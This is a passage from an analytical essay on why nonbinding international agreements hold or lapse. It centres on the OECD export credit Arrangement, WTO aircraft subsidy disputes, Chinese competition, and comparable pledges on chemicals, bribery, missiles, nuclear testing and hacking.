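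Each country took the other to the WTO, and in August 1999 each lost the case against it. Brazil had 90 days to withdraw its subsidies. It revised PROEX in November but went on issuing bonds to honor commitments it had already made. In May 2000 a WTO panel found that Brazil had not complied, and in July the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, upheld that finding. In December the WTO authorized Canada to take countermeasures worth C$344.2 million a year.

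Six days before that authorization, Brazil's central bank had issued a third version of PROEX. It required interest rates for regional aircraft, after the subsidy, to meet the Arrangement's minimum. Canada challenged this version too, but the 2001 WTO panel found that PROEX no longer required Brazil to break the treaty, because officials could refuse or reduce a payment. The panel cleared only the program's rules, not individual loans, and added that Brazil might well subsidize many sales in practice.

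After its own defeat, Canada had issued the *Canada Account Policy Guideline* (1999) to ensure that loans from the account complied with the Arrangement. A WTO panel decided in 2000 that this was not enough, because the Arrangement then allowed derogations and matching.

Within months, Canada made such a loan. In October 2000 it learned that Embraer had made an offer to Air Wisconsin, an American airline, that included financing Canada considered cheaper than the market would provide. Canada decided to match it, and in January 2001 the industry minister, Brian Tobin, announced that the airline would get a better rate than a commercial lender would normally give. Canada also had Air Wisconsin confirm in writing that the Canadian offer was no more generous than Embraer's.

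Brazil challenged the loan. Canada first argued that the safe harbor covered it because the Arrangement permitted matching. It later argued that the loan was not a subsidy, because Embraer's offer showed what the market would provide. In the WTO's *Canada* (2002), the panel rejected both arguments. It accepted Brazil's assurances about the Embraer offer but concluded that Embraer had expected government support when it made the offer, so the offer was not a fair measure of the market. Neither side disputed that the offer broke the Arrangement's terms, and the panel found that matching such a derogation did not bring Canada's loan within the safe harbor. The panel also ruled against some of Canada's other aircraft loans but rejected Brazil's challenge to the lending programs as a whole.

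Canada did not cancel the Air Wisconsin loan, and a WTO arbitrator allowed Brazil to retaliate by about US$248 million (*Canada*, 2003). Neither country ever used its right to retaliate.

The binding treaty therefore failed to stop either government from financing particular sales, and a Participant knowingly risked breaking it to keep a customer. The rulings had more effect on the rules. Brazil adopted the Arrangement's minimum interest rate for aircraft, although it had never promised the Participants that it would, and the Participants abolished the derogation procedure at the start of 2004.

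They then returned to a nonbinding agreement. In July 2007 Brazil and the Participants agreed on new aircraft rules, separate from the main Arrangement, with Brazil as a full member. The OECD reports that the rules included a way to exchange information and resolve disputes early. The members revised them in 2011, partly to deal with disagreements about a sale while it was still under way and so avoid litigation elsewhere. Brazil brought another WTO case against Canada in 2017, but it mainly concerned public money for developing a Bombardier jet, and Brazil dropped it in 2021.

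Other parts of the Arrangement have also changed to fit WTO law. The Participants designed the minimum risk premiums of 1997 to cover agencies' long-term costs and losses, which is the treaty's test for guarantees. In 2010 they added minimum premiums for the risk that a particular buyer will default, partly to protect their agencies from WTO challenges. They have not fully solved the problem of matching, which Jennekens and Klasen say still needs clarification.

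### Did legal force improve compliance?

If binding law explained the Arrangement's record, agencies under a legal duty should have complied better than those without one. Levit tested this with her four-point compliance index.

| Group in 2003 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Participants in the EU | 3.3 |
| Participants outside the EU | 3.6 |
| Outsiders applying to join the EU | 3.4 |
| Other outsiders in the sample | 2.3 |

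EU members scored slightly lower than the other Participants, although EU law bound them to every rule. The gap does not show that the law had no effect, because poorly documented programs in Greece and Spain lowered the EU average. The Community also incorporated the Arrangement in its first month, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

The American record is similar to the European one. Congress wrote only some of the rules into law, yet in 2003 Ex-Im Bank followed both kinds, including the minimum premiums, which were not in the statute and which its staff had resisted. Levit also found no improvement across the G7 countries after governments concluded the WTO treaty in 1994. Between the mid-1990s and 2003, Italy's score rose from 3.3 to 3.8, while Canada's fell from 3.7 to 3.3.

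Her WTO test is weaker than it looks. A 1979 subsidies code contained an almost identical exemption, so the Participants had already been covered by a version of the safe harbor for most of the Arrangement's life. The 1995 change was mainly in enforcement, because losing governments could no longer block rulings. The G7 scores were also too high to rise much, and the index left out aircraft loans and allowed for notified derogations, so it could not have captured the main effects of the WTO rulings.

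Levit concludes that legal backing was not decisive for the Participants but probably was for some outsiders. The gap between EU applicants and other outsiders, 3.4 against 2.3, is much larger than any gap among members. Before joining, the applicants had to show that they could apply EU law, including the Arrangement. Legal backing may not explain the whole gap, since several applicants set up their agencies only in the 1990s and could build the rules in from the start.

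EU law did not yet bind the applicants. They complied because they wanted to join the EU, just as Brazil changed PROEX while facing Canadian retaliation. In both cases, binding law gave outsiders a reason to follow rules that the Participants had written for themselves. The evidence up to 2003 fits Levit's view that the Participants would have complied without binding law. Legal backing may matter more now that they can no longer depart from the rules by giving notice, but nobody has published comparable scores for the years after 2003.

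### Three nonbinding rules that became treaties

Governments turned nonbinding rules on hazardous chemicals, nuclear accidents and foreign bribery into treaties, after delays of very different lengths. The Participants never did this with the Arrangement.

| | Nonbinding rules | Treaty adopted | Time between them | Treaty in force | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in hazardous chemicals | 1989 | September 1998 | About 9 years | February 2004 | Demand from developing countries, endorsed at the 1992 Rio summit |
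| Notice of nuclear accidents | January 1985 | September 1986 | 20 months | October 1986 | The Chernobyl disaster |
| Bribery of foreign officials | May 1994 | November 1997 | 3.5 years | February 1999 | American pressure and fear of acting alone |

These cases show what governments lacked and wanted a treaty to provide, but because governments reached a treaty in all of them, we can't use them to estimate how often nonbinding rules become binding.

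**Hazardous chemicals.** In 1989 the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme introduced a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent. When a country banned a pesticide or industrial chemical because of its dangers, the two organizations sent other governments a summary of the evidence. Each government could then declare whether it would accept imports, and exporting countries were supposed to respect its decision. This let health ministries without laboratories use research done elsewhere.

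At the Rio summit in 1992, governments called for a binding version of the voluntary procedure by 2000. Negotiations began in 1996 and led to the Rotterdam Convention in 1998. The voluntary procedure continued until the treaty took effect, which gave officials years of practice with its forms and contact points. The main practical change was that exporting governments had to make private companies obey an importing country's decision, through domestic law if necessary.

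The treaty gave the rules more force but also made adding a chemical to the list harder and slower. Under the voluntary procedure, a ban in one country could be enough. The convention normally requires bans or severe restrictions in two different regions, followed by a consensus of all the parties. Since 2006, a small group of countries has used the consensus rule to keep chrysotile asbestos, a known cause of cancer, off the list. The United States, a major exporter that took part in the voluntary procedure, signed the convention but has never ratified it.

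**Nuclear accidents.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published guidelines in January 1985 on when a government should tell its neighbors about a release of radioactive material and what it should report. The Soviet Union, an IAEA member, gave its neighbors no warning when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening.

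Negotiators drew on the guidelines to draft a treaty in about four weeks that summer. Governments adopted it in September, five months after the accident, and it took effect a month later. The guidelines saved time, but it was the disaster that persuaded governments to accept a duty they had avoided. Even then, they made it voluntary to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

The convention gave the IAEA a permanent role in collecting and passing on warnings. Governments named contact points, and the agency now runs an emergency center and regular exercises. The duty to report is harder to enforce. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, and Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source. The convention applies only to releases that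 could matter for another country's safety, and the country where the accident happens is the first to judge whether a release qualifies. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health, so a government could argue that it did not have to report them.

**Foreign bribery.** In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Other exporting countries did not follow, and some, including Germany and France, let companies deduct such bribes from their taxable income. American firms complained that they were losing contracts, and in 1988 Congress told the administration to seek an agreement at the OECD. This led to a 1994 recommendation that members take steps against foreign bribery and a 1996 recommendation that they end the tax deductions.

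The next step was difficult because no government wanted to restrain its own exporters first. France and Germany argued for a treaty that would bind everyone at the same time. American officials suspected a delaying tactic, since ratification could take years. They preferred to get new criminal laws through another recommendation. In May 1997 the members agreed to negotiate a treaty but finish it by the end of the year. It would take effect once five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60 percent of that group's exports, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify without much fear that its main competitors would stay out.

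All 46 parties have made foreign bribery a crime, and tax deductions for it have largely disappeared. In 2008 the German company Siemens, which could once have deducted such payments, agreed to pay American and German authorities about $1.6 billion over bribes in many countries. Enforcement has been much less even, and many parties have punished few companies or none.

Large states have also put other interests ahead of the treaty. In 2006 Britain ended an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia, citing national security, although the treaty bars prosecutors from considering relations with other countries. Other members criticized the decision and Britain's outdated law, which Parliament replaced in 2010. In February 2025 President Trump suspended most new cases under the American law for 180 days, and the Justice Department resumed them in June with narrower priorities. The United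 States, which had pressed hardest for the treaty, remained a party throughout.

The chemicals and bribery treaties changed most where governments had to control private companies, which a promise between officials could not do. Export credit agencies are different because they belong to governments or act on their behalf. A finance ministry can usually tell its agency what interest rate to charge without making anything a crime, which may be one reason the Participants could manage without a treaty of their own.

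## How outside competitors weaken an agreement

Brazil adopted the Arrangement's minimum interest rate for aircraft while Canada was threatening to retaliate. The Participants have had no comparable influence over China, which never joined the Arrangement and has become a far larger export lender than Brazil. Bunte and colleagues cite American estimates that Chinese export-related finance grew from about 10 percent of the G7 total in 2008 to roughly 100 percent in 2018.

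An outsider can use the members' own rules to undercut them. If the Participants have all agreed to charge at least 5 percent, a lender outside the group knows it can beat them all by charging 4.9 percent. Kohler and Reuter, who described the Arrangement as a cartel, warned in 1986 that newly industrializing countries would do best by charging just below the minimum. In a 2017 document, the Export-Import Bank of China said it would do that for strategic partners. An official at Ex-Im Bank told Bunte and colleagues that Chinese lenders also gave borrowers more time before the first repayment and set no conditions on bribery, the environment or human rights.

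An export lender outside the Arrangement harms some members more than others because it takes contracts from particular members. Those that sell to the same buyers as China lose the most. A country that refuses to join a climate agreement, by contrast, gets the same benefit from lower emissions as everyone else.

Matching works less well against an outsider than against another member, because the rival offer is harder to confirm. The Export-Import Bank of China puts confidentiality clauses in its loans to governments, according to the U.S. Export-Import Bank's 2026 *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition*. Since the Air Wisconsin ruling, a matched loan may also fall outside the WTO safe harbor. As a WTO member, China is also subject to the subsidies treaty, but a government bringing a case would need evidence of the same hidden terms.

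### A model of how defection spreads

Bunte and colleagues think the members' reactions to each other did more damage than Chinese competition did directly. In the version of *Cascading Noncompliance* published in the *Review of International Political Economy* in 2021, they argue that the members most exposed to Chinese competition defected first, and that others then defected because they had to compete with those members as well as with China.

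The working paper sets out this argument as a simple model:

value of complying = benefit − cost − exposure to governments that do not comply

Each government's exposures to all its rivals add up to 1, so if a fifth of Korea's competition comes from China, Korea's exposure to China is 0.2. A government complies as long as the result is positive.

In this example, Korea, Canada and France belong to the agreement, and China does not. Each member gets a benefit of 1 from the agreement and gives up 0.5 to carry it out. At first, China accounts for 0.2 of each member's exposure, and the other two members account for 0.4 each. Chinese exporters then enter Korea's markets, raising China's share of Korea's exposure to 0.6.

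| | Korea | Canada | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is a minor rival to all three | 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| China becomes Korea's main rival | 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Korea stops complying | −0.1 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.1 | −0.1 |

Canada and France defect because Korea, which accounts for 0.4 of their exposure, has stopped complying. The Chinese competition they face has not increased since the beginning.

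With these numbers, a member defects once more than half of its competition comes from governments that do not comply. If Korea accounted for only 0.25 of Canada's exposure, Canada's exposure to noncompliers would be 0.45, so complying would still be worth 0.05 and Canada would stay. Defection therefore spreads most easily among close competitors, which also have the most to gain from an agreement to limit competition.

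The model leaves out some important features of the Arrangement. It treats compliance as all or nothing, although an agency can keep the interest rate rules and look for an advantage elsewhere. It also keeps the benefit at 1 however many members defect, but a government gains less from restraint when fewer rivals share it, which would make defection spread faster. Matching would slow the spread, because it lets a member protect a particular sale without giving up the rules altogether.

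### Lending outside the rules

According to Bunte and colleagues, members have defected mostly by lending in ways the Arrangement does not cover. Suppose a Japanese manufacturer wants to sell a turbine to the power project in Brazil. If the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) lends the project money on condition that it buys the Japanese turbine, the loan is an ordinary export credit and must follow the Arrangement. JBIC and other agencies have several alternatives to such a loan.

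An agency can drop the condition and make an untied loan. The borrower may buy the Japanese turbine anyway, especially if it hopes to borrow from JBIC again. An agency can also provide investment support, for example by lending to a Japanese company that owns part of the power plant. The company can then order the turbine from Japan. Or the agency can lend through a market window, which usually does require the borrower to buy national goods but falls outside the Arrangement because the lender says it operates commercially.

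In an Ex-Im Bank report that Bunte and colleagues quote, a Korean official said investment support was attractive because it let the agency be flexible about costs and about how much of a project's equipment came from Korea, adding that "the sky is our limit".

Some agencies have also changed which sales they will support. In 2016, for instance, Austria's agency cut the share of an export's value that had to be Austrian from half to a quarter. The Arrangement does not regulate national content, so Austria broke no rule, but the change let the agency compete for sales it would previously have had to turn down.

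Governments can have reasons for making these loans other than avoiding the rules. A company that builds a factory abroad may need its government's support even if it has no foreign competitor for a particular sale. But EXIM's account of PUSH, Italy's untied program, suggests that winning exports was an important aim. The Italian agency has since tightened the program and paused new support for borrowers and industries that had not bought Italian goods. EXIM calls the new version "semi-tied" because the agency expects some benefit for the national economy but doesn't require a particular purchase.

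### Who moved first?

To test the model, Bunte and colleagues measured how closely each member's export markets resembled China's. Japan's and Korea's were the most similar, and American officials and an association of European contractors said these two countries were the first to move away from ordinary export credits. By 2017, such credits made up only about 3 percent of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation's finance.

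Other agencies followed. In a 2014 survey, some clients of New Zealand's agency complained that they were losing sales because other countries offered longer repayment terms. The agency lengthened some of its own terms and introduced new products in 2016, and Australia expanded its agency's powers the next year. Canada introduced a program that other agencies wanted to copy. The Ex-Im Bank official said that at a recent G20 meeting all the other agencies had asked the Canadians and Italians to explain what they were doing.

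The evidence that agencies copied each other is stronger than the evidence that the copying began with China. Austrian officials justified their lower content requirement by pointing to Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries, which they said had relaxed their requirements "some time ago". That fits the idea that competition spread among members, but the list doesn't include Japan or Korea. The measure of exposure also compares where countries sell rather than what they sell. Japan and China could export to the same countries without competing for many of the same contracts.

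Bunte and colleagues also consider whether the United States caused the breakdown by losing its influence over the group. The United States had once pressed other governments to accept stricter rules, but Tea Party Republicans had weakened Ex-Im Bank. Bunte and colleagues reject this explanation because the members changed their lending one after another and did not blame the United States. The staggered timing is weak evidence, however, because some governments may have depended more than others on American leadership or noticed its decline sooner.

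Governments with a larger role in the economy may have been more willing to expand official lending. This fits Japan and Korea, but Britain and Canada, which rely more on private finance, also found inventive alternatives. Competition between agencies better explains those later cases.

*Power transitions and global trade governance* (Hopewell, 2021) also concludes that China's rise has profoundly changed export credit. But both studies examine the same agreement, so they cannot show how often outsiders have this effect. Bunte and colleagues identified 36 informal international organizations with at least ten G20 countries as members in 2010. China was outside 13 of them, including the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of missile technology. Export credit was the only case in which they examined how an agreement breaks down.

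### The failed attempt to bring China in

The Participants first tried to solve the problem by negotiating with China. In February 2012 President Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, then China's vice president, launched talks on new export credit rules that would include countries outside the Arrangement. They hoped to reach an agreement by 2014. These talks became the International Working Group on Export Credits.

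In 2014 the European Commission reported that OECD members were still doing most of the work. Apart from South Africa and Turkey, many of the other governments were reluctant to contribute. In a 2018 survey of export credit professionals, only 13 percent thought the group had made progress, and 64 percent had never heard of it.

The EU and ten other members suspended the technical negotiations on 19 November 2020. According to the Council of the European Union's *Report on developments in the EU's export finance system* (2026), two of the main disagreements were over disclosing the terms of their loans and over whether every member should commit to international standards meant to keep borrowers from taking on too much debt. The EU considers each year whether to call a meeting of vice ministers, and in 2025 it again decided that there had not been enough progress to justify one.

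China had less reason to accept limits than the original members had in the 1970s, when subsidies were straining their budgets. Bunte and colleagues cite an internal Chinese document that allowed the Export-Import Bank of China to cover certain bad loans from its reserves and record any remaining loss in that year's accounts. They infer that the bank faced weaker financial constraints than its competitors in the Arrangement. The members also lacked an obvious threat like the one the United States had used against France. They could offer cheaper loans, but that would restart the subsidy race they were trying to prevent.

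China later reduced its agencies' lending anyway. EXIM estimates that their medium- and long-term export support fell from a peak of about $39 billion in 2018 to $23.5 billion in 2025. The decline followed project failures and defaults, which had led the Chinese banking regulator to tighten its risk rules in 2017. China's interest in avoiding bad loans seems to have restrained the agencies more than eight years of talks did.

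But the fall in export credit may overstate China's retreat from overseas lending. EXIM found that state-owned companies and banks were taking over some of the Chinese agencies' work in industries such as semiconductors and telecommunications. The export credit figures leave out much of this financing. The agencies also did not answer EXIM's request for data, so it had to estimate their lending from news reports, commercial databases and academic research.

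### How much lending the Arrangement covers

In 2019 Ex-Im Bank estimated that the Arrangement's share of official trade-related finance worldwide had fallen from close to 100 percent in 1999 to about a third. Bunte and colleagues use this estimate as evidence that the agreement was breaking down. The bank's newer figures, used to calculate the percentages in the last row, show that the share has since recovered.

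| Official support in billions of dollars | 2017 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export credits under the Arrangement | 58.9 | 67.4 | 98.5 |
| Other export credits | 50.6 | 11.4 | 24.1 |
| Investment support | 82.0 | 52.1 | 52.5 |
| Untied support | 13.7 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| Market windows | 2.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Total | 208.0 | 152.8 | 197.2 |
| Share under the Arrangement | 28% | 44% | 50% |

The Arrangement's share recovered because agencies lent more under it and less outside it. If lending under the Arrangement had stayed at its 2017 level, the decline in other lending would still have raised the share to 37 percent by 2025. Some of that decline may not be real, because EXIM finds Chinese investment support increasingly hard to track.

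The result also depends on what counts as competition. If we count only export credits, the Arrangement's share rose from 54 percent in 2017 to 80 percent in 2025. The broader measure, which adds three other kinds of support, is useful because agencies can use investment support and untied loans to help their exporters. But it includes loans that may have had little effect on who won a particular sale.

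The Arrangement's share of support can fall because an outsider grows, even if no Participant defects. EXIM's figures suggest that Chinese agencies provided about $47 billion of the support outside the Arrangement in 2025. Even if the Participants provided all the remaining $51 billion, about two thirds of their support that year would still have followed the rules.

That proportion leaves out $34.6 billion that agencies committed at home in 2025, for projects such as building factories to produce exports. This domestic support grew by 67 percent in a year, and Italy and Britain provided the most. Including the Participants' share of it, the Arrangement covered about 55 percent of their support, so they haven't abandoned the rules, though they have moved a good deal of money outside them.

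Members differ widely. Japan provided only about $100 million in ordinary export credits in 2025 but was the second-largest source of investment support after China. Korea is among the most regular users of untied loans, but it also provided $7.5 billion in ordinary export credits, more than Germany or the United States. Korea's record is hard to describe as either compliance or defection, which are the only two options in the model.

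When Bunte and colleagues wrote, no Participant had left the Arrangement or openly broken its limits on interest rates and repayment terms. Congress requires EXIM to list cases that seem to violate the rules or exploit gaps in them. For 2025, EXIM had heard anecdotes but received no report of a specific case. The Arrangement's procedures also still work. In August 2025 the Participants adopted a common line that made Ukraine eligible for tied aid for two years. Ukraine's income per person had risen above the usual limit, partly because its population had shrunk during the war.

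The claim that the Arrangement is unraveling depends on judging members by the agreement's purpose as well as its written rules. A government that uses an untied loan to help its exporter beat a competitor has defected by that standard. The charge is reasonable when the lender expects to gain exports, as Italy apparently did. It is less convincing when an agency supports a company's foreign investment for other reasons, and the totals combine both kinds of support.

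### The 2023 reform

The Participants also loosened their own rules. They opened negotiations in November 2020, the month the EU and its partners suspended the technical talks with China. They agreed in principle on 31 March 2023 and settled the final text on 14 July, and the new rules took effect the next day. According to the OECD, the Participants wanted more flexible financing so that their exporters could face growing competition, and also wanted to encourage climate projects.

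| | Before the reform | Since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest term for most exports | 8.5 years to rich OECD countries, 10 years elsewhere | 15 years |
| Longest term for climate projects | 18 years | 22 years |
| Longest term for nuclear plants | 18 years | 22 years |
| Minimum premium for riskier buyers on long loans | Full minimum | Up to 15 percent lower |

The Participants also let agencies adapt repayment schedules to a project's income and extended the climate terms to more industries, including clean hydrogen, low-emission manufacturing and minerals for clean energy. They allowed 15-year loans for most goods, though such a loan would have broken the rules in Levit's 2003 example. The agency and its taxpayers bear the risk of default on a 15-year loan for five years longer than on a 10-year loan.

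The reform therefore loosened the earlier limits on loan terms. But the Participants all loosened them together, so no member gained an advantage over another. They kept the interest rate floor and the basic system of minimum premiums. They also had reason to think that looser rules might bring lending back under the Arrangement, since an agency that can openly offer a 15-year loan has less need to arrange an untied one.

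There is little sign so far that this has happened. Most of the rise in the Arrangement's share came before the reform, between 2017 and 2022. The share was 46 percent in 2023 and 2024, and 50 percent in 2025. Italy and France together increased their export credits by about $17 billion in 2025, mainly because of cruise ships and one large nuclear project. Total lending under the Arrangement rose by only about $14 billion, so the other Participants' combined lending fell.

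The fall in untied support, from $27.3 billion in 2023 to $17 billion in 2025, is more encouraging because the reform's supporters would expect it. But the amount has always varied widely from year to year. EXIM also reports that agencies tied some of their support to national exports again because governments were demanding more benefit for their own economies.

The climate rules have not led to a general increase in climate lending either. The Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Climate-positive export finance* (2026) describes slow progress from 2015 to 2023 that has since stalled and in places reversed. A longer repayment term can make a wind farm easier to finance, but a government must still want to support it.

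The Participants have occasionally tightened their rules despite outside competition. In October 2021 they agreed to stop supporting most coal-fired power plants, a month after Xi Jinping promised that China would build no new ones abroad. China's promise reduced the risk that Chinese companies would take the contracts. The Participants later discussed restrictions on oil and gas but could not agree. In November 2025 the EU, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom promised instead to disclose their energy loans voluntarily.

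The January 2026 text changed only the provision on the interest rate margin and some of the rules for aircraft, so the new repayment limits stayed the same. The Council of the European Union called the 2023 reform a key achievement, but it still sees the members' growing use of untied support as a threat to fair competition. It wants a second round of reform that would make tied aid more flexible and require more openness about support outside the Arrangement.

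Greater openness would help members see what their competitors are offering and decide whether to match it. It would also expose the programs many of them have built to avoid the Arrangement's limits. In the communiqué *Heads of G7 Export Credit Agencies* (2026), the agencies' leaders agreed in April to work together on the second round. They added that governments might first need to settle differences over tied aid and the purpose of any further transparency.

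## Nonbinding pledges on weapons, hacking and at summits: which held and which lapsed

Researchers study the Arrangement partly because it survived, which makes it a misleading guide to nonbinding agreements in general. If governments had tried notice and matching in ten agreements and nine had collapsed within two years, scholars would probably have written about the tenth and credited its success to notice and matching. This survivorship bias could make almost any feature of the Arrangement look useful, including its small membership. To find out whether a feature matters, we also need to study agreements that failed.

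Trade finance may also be a poor guide to relations between military rivals. If a German agency breaks the export credit rules, Ex-Im Bank may lose a sale, but it can match the next offer. A government that secretly develops a weapon may gain an advantage its rival cannot easily undo. Five promises about weapons and hacking provide a harder test, although they are also well-known cases.

### Missile exports since 1987

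The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the closest security counterpart to the Arrangement. The G7 countries created it in 1987 to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 the members extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. It now has 35 members, including Russia. By its own account, the MTCR is an informal political understanding with no formal secretariat and no system for verifying compliance. Members decide by consensus and apply the rules through their own export laws.

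The strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. American officials based the weight on an estimate of the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build, and the distance on the Korean peninsula, the smallest area where they expected such missiles to spread. Members should almost always refuse to export these systems and must never export the factories that make them. They judge exports of less sensitive parts case by case.

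These judgments create the same temptation as in export credit. If Germany refuses to sell a guidance system to a suspicious buyer, an Italian company could take the order. Under the "no-undercut" rule, Germany tells the other members about its refusal, and Italy must consult Germany before approving a similar sale to that buyer. In CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, the missile analyst Tom Karako describes a stronger duty, to refuse whatever another member has refused. But the regime itself and the *Missile Technology FAQs* from the US Commerce Department's BIS mention only a duty to consult. The no-undercut rule encourages missile exporters to follow the strictest refusal, unlike matching in export credit, which lets every agency follow the most generous offer.

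The rule works only if members report their refusals. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) found serious lapses in two similar groups. Between 1996 and 2001, the United States told the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, about none of its 27 refusals. About half the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms, reported their refusals late.

Other governments can usually detect a missile once its owner tests it, but sales of components may stay hidden for years. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) also cannot sensibly answer a sale with one of their own, because that would spread the technology further. The United States has used sanctions instead. In 1991 it penalized two Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan, and in 1992 China promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines in return for sanctions relief. The United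 States imposed sanctions again in 1993, after concluding that the sales had continued.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) probably had some effect. State Department officials told GAO that it had helped end ballistic missile programs in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan. Nonproliferation experts thought it might also have slowed programs in India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Governments were using other tools at the same time, so GAO would not credit the regime alone. North Korea, which is not a member, sold missile equipment and expertise to Iran. Karako reports that both countries have since supplied missiles to Russia. The MTCR's rules apply to Russia's exports, so they don't cover these imports.

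Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have found restraint harder with drones, which many armies now want. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States began asking the other members to relax the drone rules in 2017. In July 2020 it decided, without consensus, to treat some large drones as less sensitive if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometers an hour. In September 2025 it began to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. An American official told Reuters that the country would otherwise cede the market to Turkey and China (Kuramitsu, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, 2025).

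Turkey, unlike China, is a member of the regime. Its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms, too little for the strictest rules to apply. A member can therefore compete for drone sales by building below the payload limit, much as an export credit agency can make an untied loan.

The same members, text and procedures covered both missiles and drones, but American restraint weakened on drones, where the market had grown and competitors were winning sales. This favors the explanation based on interests over one based on procedures.

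### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later Eisenhower announced that the Soviet Union was still testing (Eisenhower 1958, *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*). The United States and Britain refrained from testing anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped.

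Eisenhower soon loosened the American promise. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* said the moratorium would end on 31 December 1959, after which the United States would be free to test but would announce any resumption in advance. The country would also continue weapons research in the laboratory. Time's *Nuclear Test Debate* reported that the administration planned to move quietly toward testing in 1960 unless the Soviet Union made concessions. The pause had already delayed a smaller warhead for the Minuteman missile.

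Governments could detect explosions in the atmosphere fairly easily, but American scientists had found that seismographs could not reliably detect underground explosions below 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side therefore had to consider that the other might be testing in secret.

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly, announcing in August 1961 that it would resume testing and doing so on 1 September. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, it carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Relations had worsened over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the wall in August. The Soviet government also complained about France, an American ally outside the moratorium, which had carried out four tests since February 1960.

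The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962. President John Kennedy spent part of that time trying to reach a diplomatic agreement. The Soviet Union had prepared its tests in advance and got months of results before the United States responded in full. Neither government could cancel what the other had learned from a test, whereas an export credit agency can match a rival's offer before the buyer decides.

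The moratorium failed even though its main breach was obvious and the United States could respond with tests of its own. The threat of American tests was a weak deterrent because many people in both countries wanted to test anyway. In July 1961 a Gallup poll found that Americans favored testing by two to one. The National Security Archive (2003) attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest for them to detect.

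### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92

Two presidents made much larger cuts without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush promised to eliminate American nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of short-range ground missiles. He also promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, from surface ships and attack submarines. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) calls the approach "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act on its own and challenge the Soviet Union to do the same.

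The challenge was less risky than it looked because Bush had consulted the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, before the speech. Koch recounts that Gorbachev was cautious but approved a public statement that Bush was optimistic about the Soviet response. On 5 October Gorbachev announced similar measures. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he said the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and put its naval tactical weapons in storage. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and slightly expanded these promises in January 1992.

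Neither country could inspect the other's cuts. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the promises as politically binding and non-verifiable. Yet the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time. NTI's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* puts the reductions in the thousands of warheads and calls them the largest ever, although they include weapons the two countries stored rather than destroyed.

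Both governments had good reasons to keep the promises even if the other cheated. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, had dissolved in July 1991, so many American short-range weapons in Germany could reach only countries that were no longer enemies. The Soviet government had long wanted fewer American tactical weapons in Europe. It would have preferred to negotiate a formal agreement, but the country broke up within three months of Bush's speech, and warheads scattered across the new states would have endangered Russia too.

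The form of the promises also helped. Once a government has destroyed a warhead, it does not have to decide each year whether to keep its word, as it would if it had only stopped testing. Promises about stored weapons and future deployments are easier to reverse and have held up less well. In 1996 Russian officials were considering reversing the 1991 measures if NATO expanded. American officials have complained since 2004 that Russia did not carry out all its promises, but without inspections nobody outside Russia can measure the shortfall. The United States had implicitly reserved the right to return the weapons to ships and submarines in a crisis, and Congress has since required the Navy to field a new nuclear cruise missile by 2034.

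### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

For years American companies had complained that Chinese hackers stole their designs and business plans to benefit Chinese competitors. In September 2015, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit, the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions. At the summit, the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. According to CFR's *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*, they also set up two high-level working groups and a hotline.

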